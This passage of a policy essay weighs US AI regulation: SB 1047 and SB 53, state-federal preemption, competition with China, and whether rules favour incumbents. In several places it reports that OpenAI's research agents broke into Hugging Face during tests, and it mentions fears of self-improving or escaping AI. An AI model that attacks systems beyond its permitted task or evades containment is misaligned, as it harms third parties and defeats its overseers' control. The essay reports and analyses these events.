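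Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement too mild. He objected that it presents AI as promising but in need of care, when some experts think AI is more likely than not to destroy civilisation. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could contain AI systems that had begun to improve themselves. The milder wording probably attracted signatures that his version would have lost, but it leaves unclear how much danger the signatories see.

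Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, said that antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, poses a practical difficulty. If the leading companies agreed to develop AI more slowly, they might reduce a danger, but they would also be agreeing not to compete. A government could authorise and supervise the agreement, but it would have to make sure the agreement didn't just protect the companies already ahead.

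OpenAI's conduct suggests that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. After the intrusion, it paused some training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. But a pause lasting weeks after an embarrassing accident is much easier to justify to investors than one lasting years, so this doesn't refute the employees' argument about competition.

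Some legislators have reached a similar conclusion. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. They had already passed binding rules, but evidently did not think state law was enough.

### Dispersing power

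People who mainly fear concentrated power often want more developers rather than closer supervision of a few. Open-source software has helped challengers compete in concentrated markets, and open-weight models might do the same.

The main obstacle is computing power. Smith and colleagues argue that publishing a model does little to spread influence if only a few organisations can afford to run it, modify it or train the next one. The owners of widely used development tools also keep influence over how everyone else works. An open model may therefore give users more choice but leave them dependent on the same companies for computing power and tools.

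Public computing is meant to deal with this by having a government pay for computers that universities, small companies and public bodies could use without going through a large provider. The White House's 2025 plan supports wider access to computing, and France has funded the core developers of scikit-learn, a free machine learning library downloaded more than 3.5 billion times. The French example shows that public money can sustain a widely shared tool, but maintaining a software library costs far less than training a frontier model. A government that decides who gets scarce computing time also gains some of the power it was trying to disperse.

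Open release would not have prevented the accident in July. OpenAI's research model had no public users, and its agents would have behaved the same way during the tests whether the company planned to sell, publish or delete the model. More competition could make such accidents more likely by adding laboratories that run dangerous tests and putting more pressure on each to hurry. It might also limit the damage from one company's bad decisions, if the others don't make the same ones.

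A government could use both remedies, funding public computing and open models while inspecting every developer whose systems are capable enough to cause serious harm. It would have to inspect its own facilities too, since an agent trained on public computers could also escape.

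## The case for fewer rules

People who worry about AI can still object to inspections because they take time and give officials some power over the companies they inspect. Someone who expects AI-assisted cyberattacks may want defensive tools as soon as possible. Someone who fears that a government will decide what AI tells people may not want that government to license models. Opponents of regulation also argue that rules go out of date, that differing state laws multiply costs, and that restraint helps China. Different evidence bears on each argument, and some of the arguments apply only to certain kinds of rules.

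### Products that nobody builds

The harm done by an unnecessary rule is hard to see, because much of it consists of things that people never make. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, bases much of his opposition to AI-specific laws on this problem. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed for good planning is scattered among countless people. In Dickinson's account, much of that knowledge doesn't exist until people have to make a choice. A legislature that restricts deepfakes in political advertising may know that some ads deceive voters, but it can't count the parodies that people didn't make for fear of a lawsuit. Dickinson would leave most new technology to the courts, which can apply existing law on fraud, negligence and defective products once an actual dispute arises.

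Legislators may be unable to foresee what a restriction will suppress, but they also can't foresee the harm an unrestricted product will cause. Waiting for a dispute before making rules works well when the harm is limited and somebody can pay for it afterwards. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for hiring software than for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

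The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar argument for open models, which users can adapt cheaply to their own needs. It considers restricting them a greater risk than the models themselves, because of the innovation and liberty that would be lost. It cites a January 2026 study in which open models had more than 90% of closed models' capabilities. That figure could support either side, because open models that come closer to closed ones are more useful to attackers as well as to legitimate users.

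### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California lawmakers responded to objections of this kind by replacing a strict bill with a lighter one. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

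Developers of open models objected mainly to being responsible for what other people did with copies they couldn't control. Late amendments partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and by making anyone who spent more than $10 million on a large enough retraining responsible for the result. But removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent copies altered this way from causing critical harm.

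The bill might not have affected any open model at first. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading open-weight model that summer, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the bill's threshold. The bill's opponents were worried about later models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has a similar size threshold but requires much less of developers.

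| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| **Safety plan** | Required | Required only of developers above $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish it |
| **Release of a dangerous model** | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban, but developers must publish a report with each new model |
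| **Shutdown capability** | Required | Not required |
| **Outside audit** | Every year | Not required |
| **Reporting of safety incidents** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| **Employees who report dangers** | Protected | Protected |

Under SB 53, a developer can publish a model's weights without promising to control the copies, which removes open-model developers' main objection. But the state can't use the law to stop a release that the developer itself has described as risky.

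No one seems to have measured yet what SB 53 has cost developers or whether it has slowed their research. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), so the law evidently didn't drive investors away. But half of that money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already in California, and nobody knows how much would have come without the law.

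Better measurements exist for a different kind of law, the European Union's data-protection regulation (GDPR), and Dickinson cites several studies of it. In one, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues estimated that the number of new apps entering Google's store fell by half after the regulation took effect. That is a large loss, although some of the missing apps may have been ones the law was meant to discourage. GDPR applies even to small app makers, whereas SB 53 applies only to developers with enormous training runs.

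### Rules that go out of date

Government agencies can spend so long making a rule legally defensible that the technology changes before the rule takes effect. Dickinson thinks this problem is worse for precise rules, such as a speed limit, than for broad standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. People know in advance what a precise rule requires, but someone has to rewrite it when the facts change. A court applying a standard can consider the facts at the time.

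The computing threshold in SB 1047 is a precise rule of this kind. Two years later, the same number appeared in a Utah bill and in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a developer could match a 2024 model two years later with about an eighth of the computation. Matching a model that just reached the threshold in 2024 would then take about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and none of these bills would cover the new model.

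A threshold therefore has to fall over time if it is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger, and rise if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was replaced before it took effect. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. Legislators postponed it until June 2026, and in May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. This is weak evidence for Dickinson's argument, because "reasonable care" is a broad standard of the sort he prefers, and the pressure on Colorado came from politics and lawsuits rather than from a change in technology.

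Dickinson's alternative now faces a serious test. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which is specific to AI. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

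The suit partly supports Dickinson, because Bonta could sue without waiting for a new statute. But he sued four months after the attack, and no court has yet decided whether unsafe testing of a model can be a public nuisance. Nuisance law also gives developers less guidance on how to comply than a rule requiring them to keep their monitors on during tests would.

### The cost of differing state laws

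A company that sells throughout the United States may have to comply with the laws of fifty states. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also warned that states may define AI products differently and that small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

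When two laws impose conflicting duties, a company may be unable to obey both, which is a good reason for a national rule. However, Schruers's example comes from online safety, so it is weak evidence about laws for frontier developers.

CCIA's figures are less persuasive. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but only the 131 that states enacted can bind anybody. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. More than nine-tenths of the estimated saving therefore comes from a forecast of economic growth based on CCIA's own assumptions, not from a measurement of what companies spend on compliance.

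States have so far proposed similar rules for frontier developers. Utah's HB 286 would have used the same computing threshold as SB 53, reserved its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year, and given them the same 15 days to report safety incidents. A developer could probably have reused much of its paperwork in both states. A small business would have had no duties under either law unless it trained an enormous model. Still, each additional state law adds a regulator to report to, and courts in different states can interpret the same words differently.

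Someone who worries about AI catastrophes may also prefer one national rule, since a disaster wouldn't stop at a state border. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks while states keep authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), would accept a common standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections. They disagree with the industry more about how strict a national standard should be than about whether to have one.

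### Competition with China

The argument from competition with China starts from a serious fear that an authoritarian government will have better AI than its democratic rivals. Executive Order 14365, which President Donald Trump signed in December 2025, makes it national policy to keep America's AI "dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" framework. Earlier that year, OpenAI had argued that state laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.

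Whether a rule helps China depends on what it delays. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident takes staff time but doesn't stop a training run. Rules for software used in hiring may slow the adoption of AI, which could matter for economic competition, but they hardly affect how soon a lab can train its next frontier model.

Competition with China is a strong argument against a pause in frontier training, but it doesn't automatically extend to a law like SB 53. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If Chinese developers kept working during a six-month pause in American training, they might close most of that gap. A licence required only before release would probably cause less delay, because the developer could work on its next model while it waited.

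Restricting American open-weight models could help Chinese companies even without slowing American research. Cato points out that people in the United States and abroad want such models. If American companies couldn't supply them, many of these users would presumably choose Chinese ones. The United States would then lose influence and customers rather than technical leadership.

Some rules are meant to slow China down. The United States restricts exports of the advanced chips used to train AI, but in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. In November, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions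 to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese users remote access to them.

The administration cited American dominance as a reason to override state AI laws in the same month that it relaxed its limits on chip sales. Someone who thinks the race with China matters most has more reason to support tighter chip controls than to oppose a requirement to publish safety plans.

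### Government power over firms and speech

An official who can approve or block a model can also use that power to punish a company or change its model's output. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use, and the administration later forced two of the company's models off the market. Cato sees open models as protection against this top-down control. Dickinson argues that general laws are safer because they apply to everyone, "politically favored or not", whereas laws for a single technology invite biased enforcement.

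A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, shows how government could influence a model's answers. On 1 July 2026 the commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that steer AI outputs towards undisclosed ideological goals. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering*, the FTC reasons that consumers expect an AI system to try to be accurate, so a company that secretly gives it another objective may be deceiving them. The FTC's examples of such objectives include avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal exposure. To avoid liability, a company would have to prominently disclose that the system isn't designed to give the best possible answer.

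A rule against deceiving customers requires someone to decide which answers are accurate and which are ideological. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The consultant Noah Kenney raised a related worry about compelled speech in Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. If officials define a "neutral" answer, they may in effect force companies to express the government's views.

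The administration made a similar accusation against Colorado. Its executive order claimed that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination would embed ideological bias in AI models, and the Justice Department supported a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the law. Someone who fears politicised AI could reasonably oppose both Colorado's original law and the FTC's proposal.

The FTC case also weakens Dickinson's claim that general laws are safer, because the commission was relying on a broad ban on deceptive business practices that isn't specific to AI. The government also acted against Anthropic without a comprehensive federal AI law. Passing fewer AI laws would leave such powers as they are, whereas a well-drafted law could restrain them. Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, would make the Commerce Department persuade a judge before blocking a model. The free-speech objection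 is strongest against rules that give officials wide discretion, such as a vague licensing test, and much weaker against a duty to report accidents.

### The preemption fight, 2025 to December 2026

Supporters of preemption first sought it through Congress. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add the moratorium to a defence bill also failed (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

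Trump then issued an executive order in December that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules that alter AI outputs. Butler replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In its proposed statement, the FTC says that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict, but Moriarty finds no meaningful argument for this in the text.

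Political pressure had more effect. In February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Republican primary voters don't seem to have minded the bill. Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce it, defeated a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in the June primary. Pressure failed in Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law after CCIA had asked him to veto it.

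In March the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, offered a compromise in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year ban, warning that technology companies would use it in court against other state laws.

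Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If AI changes that quickly, the argument about outdated rules also counts against preemption, because Congress can't predict which new dangers states will need to deal with during a freeze.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, the areas where most of SB 53's requirements fall. But states would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors and control of their own purchasing.

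Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on the 19th Trahan published an outline that would change the bill to "floor preemption", in which a federal floor overrides weaker state rules but lets stricter ones stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". That could be hard to decide if, say, one law required faster reports and another more detailed ones. A floor would also give the industry little of the uniformity it wants, because states could still set different, stricter rules.

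In early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. The Justice Department had folded its AI task force into a new one for "super intelligence", described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Neither the original task force nor the FTC's theory had yet produced a court ruling. States could still pass AI laws, though some risked losing broadband money. They could also sue under older laws, as California and at least eight other states were doing against OpenAI.

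Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. She might not need his support in the House, where Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in January. In the Senate they will have 56, four short of the number usually needed to end debate, and Trump could veto a bill that leaves the strictest state laws in place.

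## How rules can favour large established firms

A rule that every AI company dislikes can still help some of them compete against the others, even though trade groups fight state AI laws on behalf of the whole industry. Incumbents, the firms already established when a rule is introduced, can often bear its costs more easily than newcomers, and they may have helped to write it. People who fear concentrated power are therefore suspicious when large AI companies support safety rules. Economists have worked out when that suspicion makes sense.

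### Fixed costs

Some costs of obeying a rule barely depend on a company's size. Writing a safety plan or hiring an outside evaluator costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so these costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

In a hypothetical example where *F* is $5 million, a company with $20 million in revenue would spend 25% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.05%. The larger company probably has more models to test, but even if it spent $50 million, ten times as much, that would be only 0.5% of its revenue.

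A newcomer has to decide whether entering the market is worth it at all. If *m* is its margin, the share of each dollar of sales left after the cost of serving customers, and *E*(*S*) is the yearly sales it expects, it can afford to enter only if:

*m* × *E*(*S*) ≥ *F*

If compliance costs $5 million a year, a firm with a 50% margin needs expected sales of at least $10 million a year to cover it, and more if it has other fixed costs. Uncertainty makes this harder. A start-up with a one-in-five chance of selling $30 million a year, and otherwise nothing, has expected sales of $6 million and an expected margin of $3 million, so it would stay out of the market even though it could easily pay for compliance if it succeeded. If the duty began only once sales passed $20 million, the start-up's expected compliance cost would fall to $1 million and entering would make sense.

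This arithmetic matters less for frontier developers. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a further $5 million would add less than 5% to that. The price of computing power already keeps most companies from developing frontier models, even without regulation. The fixed-cost objection is stronger against rules that cover companies adapting other developers' models, or that require the same tests for every model regardless of size.

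### Licences, standards and rivals' costs

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. It may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, curbs on substitute products or help with fixing prices. He thought a powerful industry would usually rather have limits on entry than cash subsidies, because new firms would claim part of any subsidy, whereas licensing can keep them out. His theory predicts that established firms with political power will seek licensing and that the licensing authority will then admit few new firms.

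He also expected small firms to have more influence through politics than their market share would give them. The American oil import quotas of 1959, for example, gave the smallest refiners an allowance three times as large, relative to their size, as the largest refiners received. Exemptions for small AI developers fit this part of his theory, which people who cite him against AI rules tend to leave out.

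Incumbents can also benefit from a standard written around what they already do. Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), gives the early example of London weavers, who got a provision into Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to match London's dimensions. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, point out that a mandatory standard may exclude competitors at almost no cost to a dominant firm, whereas a price war costs it money from the start. The dominant firm can gain even if its competitors stay in business, because higher costs make them produce less, and it can then raise its price or take their customers. One would therefore expect incumbents to support mandatory standards they already meet.

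A rule can pay for incumbents even if it raises their own costs, provided that it raises their rivals' costs enough. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, show that a group of firms gains when the market price rises by more than the group's own average cost. In a competitive market where all firms respond to prices equally strongly, the price rises by:

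Δ*p* = Δ*MC* / (1 + *ε*D/*ε*S)

Here Δ*MC* is the increase in the cost of supplying one more unit, averaged across the market. The elasticities *ε*D and *ε*S measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price changes.

In another invented case, incumbents have half the market, and a rule adds $1 to their cost per unit and $9 to their rivals', an average of $5. If buyers and sellers are equally responsive to price, the price rises by $2.50, so incumbents gain about $1.50 per unit and rivals lose about $6.50. If buyers are nine times as responsive as sellers, the price rises by only 50 cents, so incumbents also lose about 50 cents per unit.

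Buyers of AI may be very sensitive to price, because many could switch to an open-weight model from a country where the rule doesn't apply. A costly American rule for hosted models could then hurt the American companies it was supposed to protect. It would also give those companies a reason to want foreign models restricted.

Unlike a cost per unit, a fixed yearly cost doesn't raise the price as long as the same firms stay in the market, so it protects incumbents mainly by discouraging newcomers or driving out the weakest rivals. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on costs that vary with output.

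Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how rules of this kind win support. In his example, Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they remove legal competition for a day. Yandle's theory predicts that commercial interests will do best when they can attach themselves to a serious public concern. It also predicts that the rules will be simple and uniform, which makes them easier to enforce, and that they will be hard to repeal. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s, he met industry representatives who feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones.

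Safety campaigners and companies that sell hosted models could form such an alliance over AI. But the opponents of restrictions have one too. Academics and small developers want open weights for the freedom they give, and Nvidia wants many small builders everywhere to buy chips. Almost any policy makes money for somebody, so the fact that a company would profit from one doesn't show that the campaigners who support it are wrong. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude".

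The evidence behind these theories was thin when economists proposed them. Salop and colleagues found little evidence that companies' pursuit of advantage alone explained food, drug or environmental rules, and noted that a rule can both benefit consumers and enrich producers. They suggested a test that can rule out this motive but can't confirm it. If a rule couldn't plausibly profit its supporters by raising rivals' costs, one can reject the theory that they wanted it for that purpose.

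### OpenAI's request for licensing

Critics' favourite example is the testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a hearing in May 2023. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked him whether powerful AI tools should need a licence, he replied, "We've been calling for this." According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape, and independent experts would check the results.

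Altman's written evidence for the same hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was less definite. He asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capability. Licensing and registration differ greatly, because a registered developer can go ahead without waiting for approval.

On its face, the proposal fits Stigler's prediction, because a leading company asked the state to control entry into its own market. Salop and Scheffman's point about standards also applies. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4, with help from outside experts, before releasing it. If a new agency had required similar testing, OpenAI would have had to change little, while a newcomer would have had to build the whole process.

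Altman answered this charge in the proposal itself, telling the senators that the law should not slow down smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at smaller scale. GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reports that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* likewise rejects licences and audits, which it calls burdensome, for projects below a "significant capability threshold".

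Requiring a licence only at the frontier addresses the complaint about small firms but not the one about future rivals. The requirement doesn't burden a start-up until it becomes good enough to threaten OpenAI, which is when the requirement would help OpenAI most. Whether it would keep anyone out depends on how the agency decides applications. An agency that had to approve every applicant who passed a published test would be much less useful to OpenAI than one that could refuse for vague reasons.

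Incumbents also disagreed with one another. IBM's representative at the hearing, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to deal with risky uses of AI, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. IBM was older and much larger than OpenAI, so size alone can't explain who wanted an agency. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry who had no frontier model to protect, supported a safety review like the one for new drugs.

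Fortune (2025) describes Altman's evidence to another Senate hearing in May 2025 as "worlds away" from his call for a licensing agency two years before. He now urged Congress to keep doing what had worked and avoid "a silly mistake". OpenAI had proposed its voluntary federal partnership that March. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI argues that most developers, open-source models and uses of current technology should face minimal additional burdens.

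The company changed course again in September 2026, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. He wanted them to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. He also said the rules should not entrench incumbents or become a way to restrict open weights. He argued that large laboratories already set their own rules privately, so public standards would reduce their power.

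A theorist of regulatory capture can explain each of these shifts. Licensing would have protected OpenAI's lead in 2023. By 2025 DeepSeek had shown that strong competitors could emerge outside American regulators' reach, so a domestic licence would have protected OpenAI less. In 2026 national requirements might have spared OpenAI from having to comply with a growing number of state laws.

But OpenAI's changes of position have other possible explanations. A new administration opposed regulation in 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Lehane says the recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to reconsider some bills it had previously declined to endorse. A theory that can explain support, opposition and renewed support reveals little about motives. OpenAI's public statements show that it has not consistently wanted stricter rules, but they can't show what its lobbyists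 ask for in private.

### Chip controls, mandatory tests and distillation

The Hindustan Times makes a broader version of the charge against Anthropic. It objects that the company's preferred remedies (chip controls, mandatory safety testing and a crackdown on distillation) "favour whoever already owns the compute".

Chip controls come closest to the textbook case of raising rivals' costs, because they deny foreign developers an essential input or make it more expensive. American incumbents gain even if nobody designed the controls for their benefit. An American start-up might gain too, since chips that can't go to China may be easier to buy at home. The controls therefore favour American companies over foreign ones more than they favour large firms over small ones. Small developers in countries that depend on restricted chips have the strongest complaint.

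Mandatory testing is a fixed cost, so its effect depends on the size of the company paying it. The tests also require computing power, and while a company with its own data centre can run them between other jobs, a smaller one has to rent the machines.

Stricter limits on distillation would hurt newcomers most directly. Distillation is one of the cheapest ways to catch up, and the leading companies need it least because they own the strongest models. Those companies have a legitimate interest in stopping people from extracting their models' abilities in breach of contract, but a law broad enough to cover ordinary distillation would also protect their lead over competitors.

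Anthropic defends these measures as protection against misuse and authoritarian governments, and its draft federal bill would place the testing duties on large developers. That is a fair answer to the claim that it wants to crush small companies, but it leaves open who would design the tests. If the evaluators learned their methods at the leading laboratories, they may assume that a safe developer has a hosted product it can monitor and withdraw, as those laboratories do. An open-weight developer could then fail because of how it releases its model, even if the model added little risk.

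### Rules that are too weak

Regulatory capture can lead to lax regulation as well as heavy rules. An industry that influences its regulator may prefer vague duties, small fines and inspectors who overlook violations. In 2006 and 2007, for example, American aviation officials let Southwest Airlines fly 46 aircraft that were overdue for safety inspections.

Companies also often oppose regulation from the start. In an article on Stigler's legacy, ProMarket (2021) notes that industries have fought new regulations too often to ignore, and that Stigler's theory has trouble explaining how regulation begins. Similarly, the trade group CCIA has fought state AI laws, and OpenAI sought relief from them in 2025. If costly rules reliably protected large AI companies, their lobbyists would have less reason to oppose those rules.

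Dickinson uses capture as an argument against passing any technology-specific laws. A few large companies gain a lot from shaping a rule, while its costs are spread over millions of people who hardly notice their share, so he expects companies such as Google and Facebook to influence the laws meant to restrain them. That is plausible, but the same imbalance also helps companies that want no law. Each member of the public gains only slightly from a lower risk of an accident, while a developer that avoids an expensive duty keeps all of the savings. His argument is a good reason to look closely at who wrote a bill, but it doesn't show that people would be better off without one.

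AI regulators may be especially easy to influence. Most people who understand how to train and test frontier models work for the companies that build them, or used to. Officials may come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable, even if they take no bribes and don't expect industry jobs. Companies also have most of the information, which is why METR's investigators depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

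A rule can be too weak and still exclude too many firms. If it requires only what the leading companies already do, it won't make them any safer, but newcomers will still have to pay to comply. One way to judge such a rule is to ask whether the largest developers would have to change anything, since they give up little by supporting a rule they already meet.

### Size thresholds

The usual remedy is to apply a rule only above a certain level of revenue, computing power or capability. Legislators have mostly based the threshold on computing power, sometimes combined with revenue.

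| Law | Training computation | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | More than 10^25 operations for the strictest duties on general-purpose models | No minimum |
| **California's SB 53** | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| **New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026** | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million |

A revenue threshold limits the burden of compliance. If compliance costs $5 million a year and only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to comply, no company spends more than 1% of its revenue on it. For a company with billions in revenue, the cost of these laws is tiny. OpenAI supports both state laws, as well as Illinois's SB 315, and Lehane hopes that states will converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt.

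The European Union's threshold is a tenth of the American ones and does not depend on revenue. Regulators presume a model above it poses "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold but below the American ones. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold that it judges equally risky.

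Open-source developers get a partial exemption from the EU AI Act. If they publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open licence, they don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers of general-purpose models must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk.

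This treats openness as a reason to reduce paperwork, but not to excuse a developer from managing serious dangers. It gives little relief to the developers of the strongest open models, who are most able to compete with closed incumbents. A downloadable model may also fail to qualify. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires some companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to the model, which is hard to reconcile with a free and open licence.

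### Where thresholds fail

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, a response economists call bunching. With a revenue threshold, the incentive may be weak. If crossing a $500 million threshold costs a company $5 million and it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales, it recovers that cost once revenue reaches $510 million. Only a company that expected to end up between $500 million and $510 million would have reason to hold back.

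Staying below a computing threshold is much easier. In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, training with 10% less computation raises the reducible part of a model's error by only about 1.6%. A developer planning a run slightly above 10^26 operations could therefore reduce it to below that level with almost no loss in performance, though this calculation doesn't show that anyone has done so. SB 53 closes two obvious loopholes by counting the revenue of affiliated companies and the computation used in later retraining.

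Computing thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. Altman told the senators in 2023 that such a threshold would have to move up or down, and that he would prefer one based on capability, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. A capability threshold would correspond more closely to danger. But finding out whether a model has crossed it requires testing, so small developers might have to pay for tests to prove that the law doesn't apply to them. A government could avoid this by testing at public expense, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.

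The most serious fault of thresholds based on computing power and revenue is that a small developer can have a dangerous model. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model uses very little computing power and may have no revenue. A well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything could train a frontier model and still avoid SB 53's heaviest duties. Lowering the thresholds to catch every such case would again impose the fixed cost of compliance on thousands of harmless developers.

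Some protections apply at a later step than AI development, so they don't depend on the developer's size. AB 1864, a California bill that OpenAI endorsed in September, would require gene-synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. Screening could stop someone from obtaining dangerous genetic material, whichever AI model had helped to design it. The bill would also impose a fixed cost on these companies, including small ones.

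## What earlier technologies show about rules and incumbents

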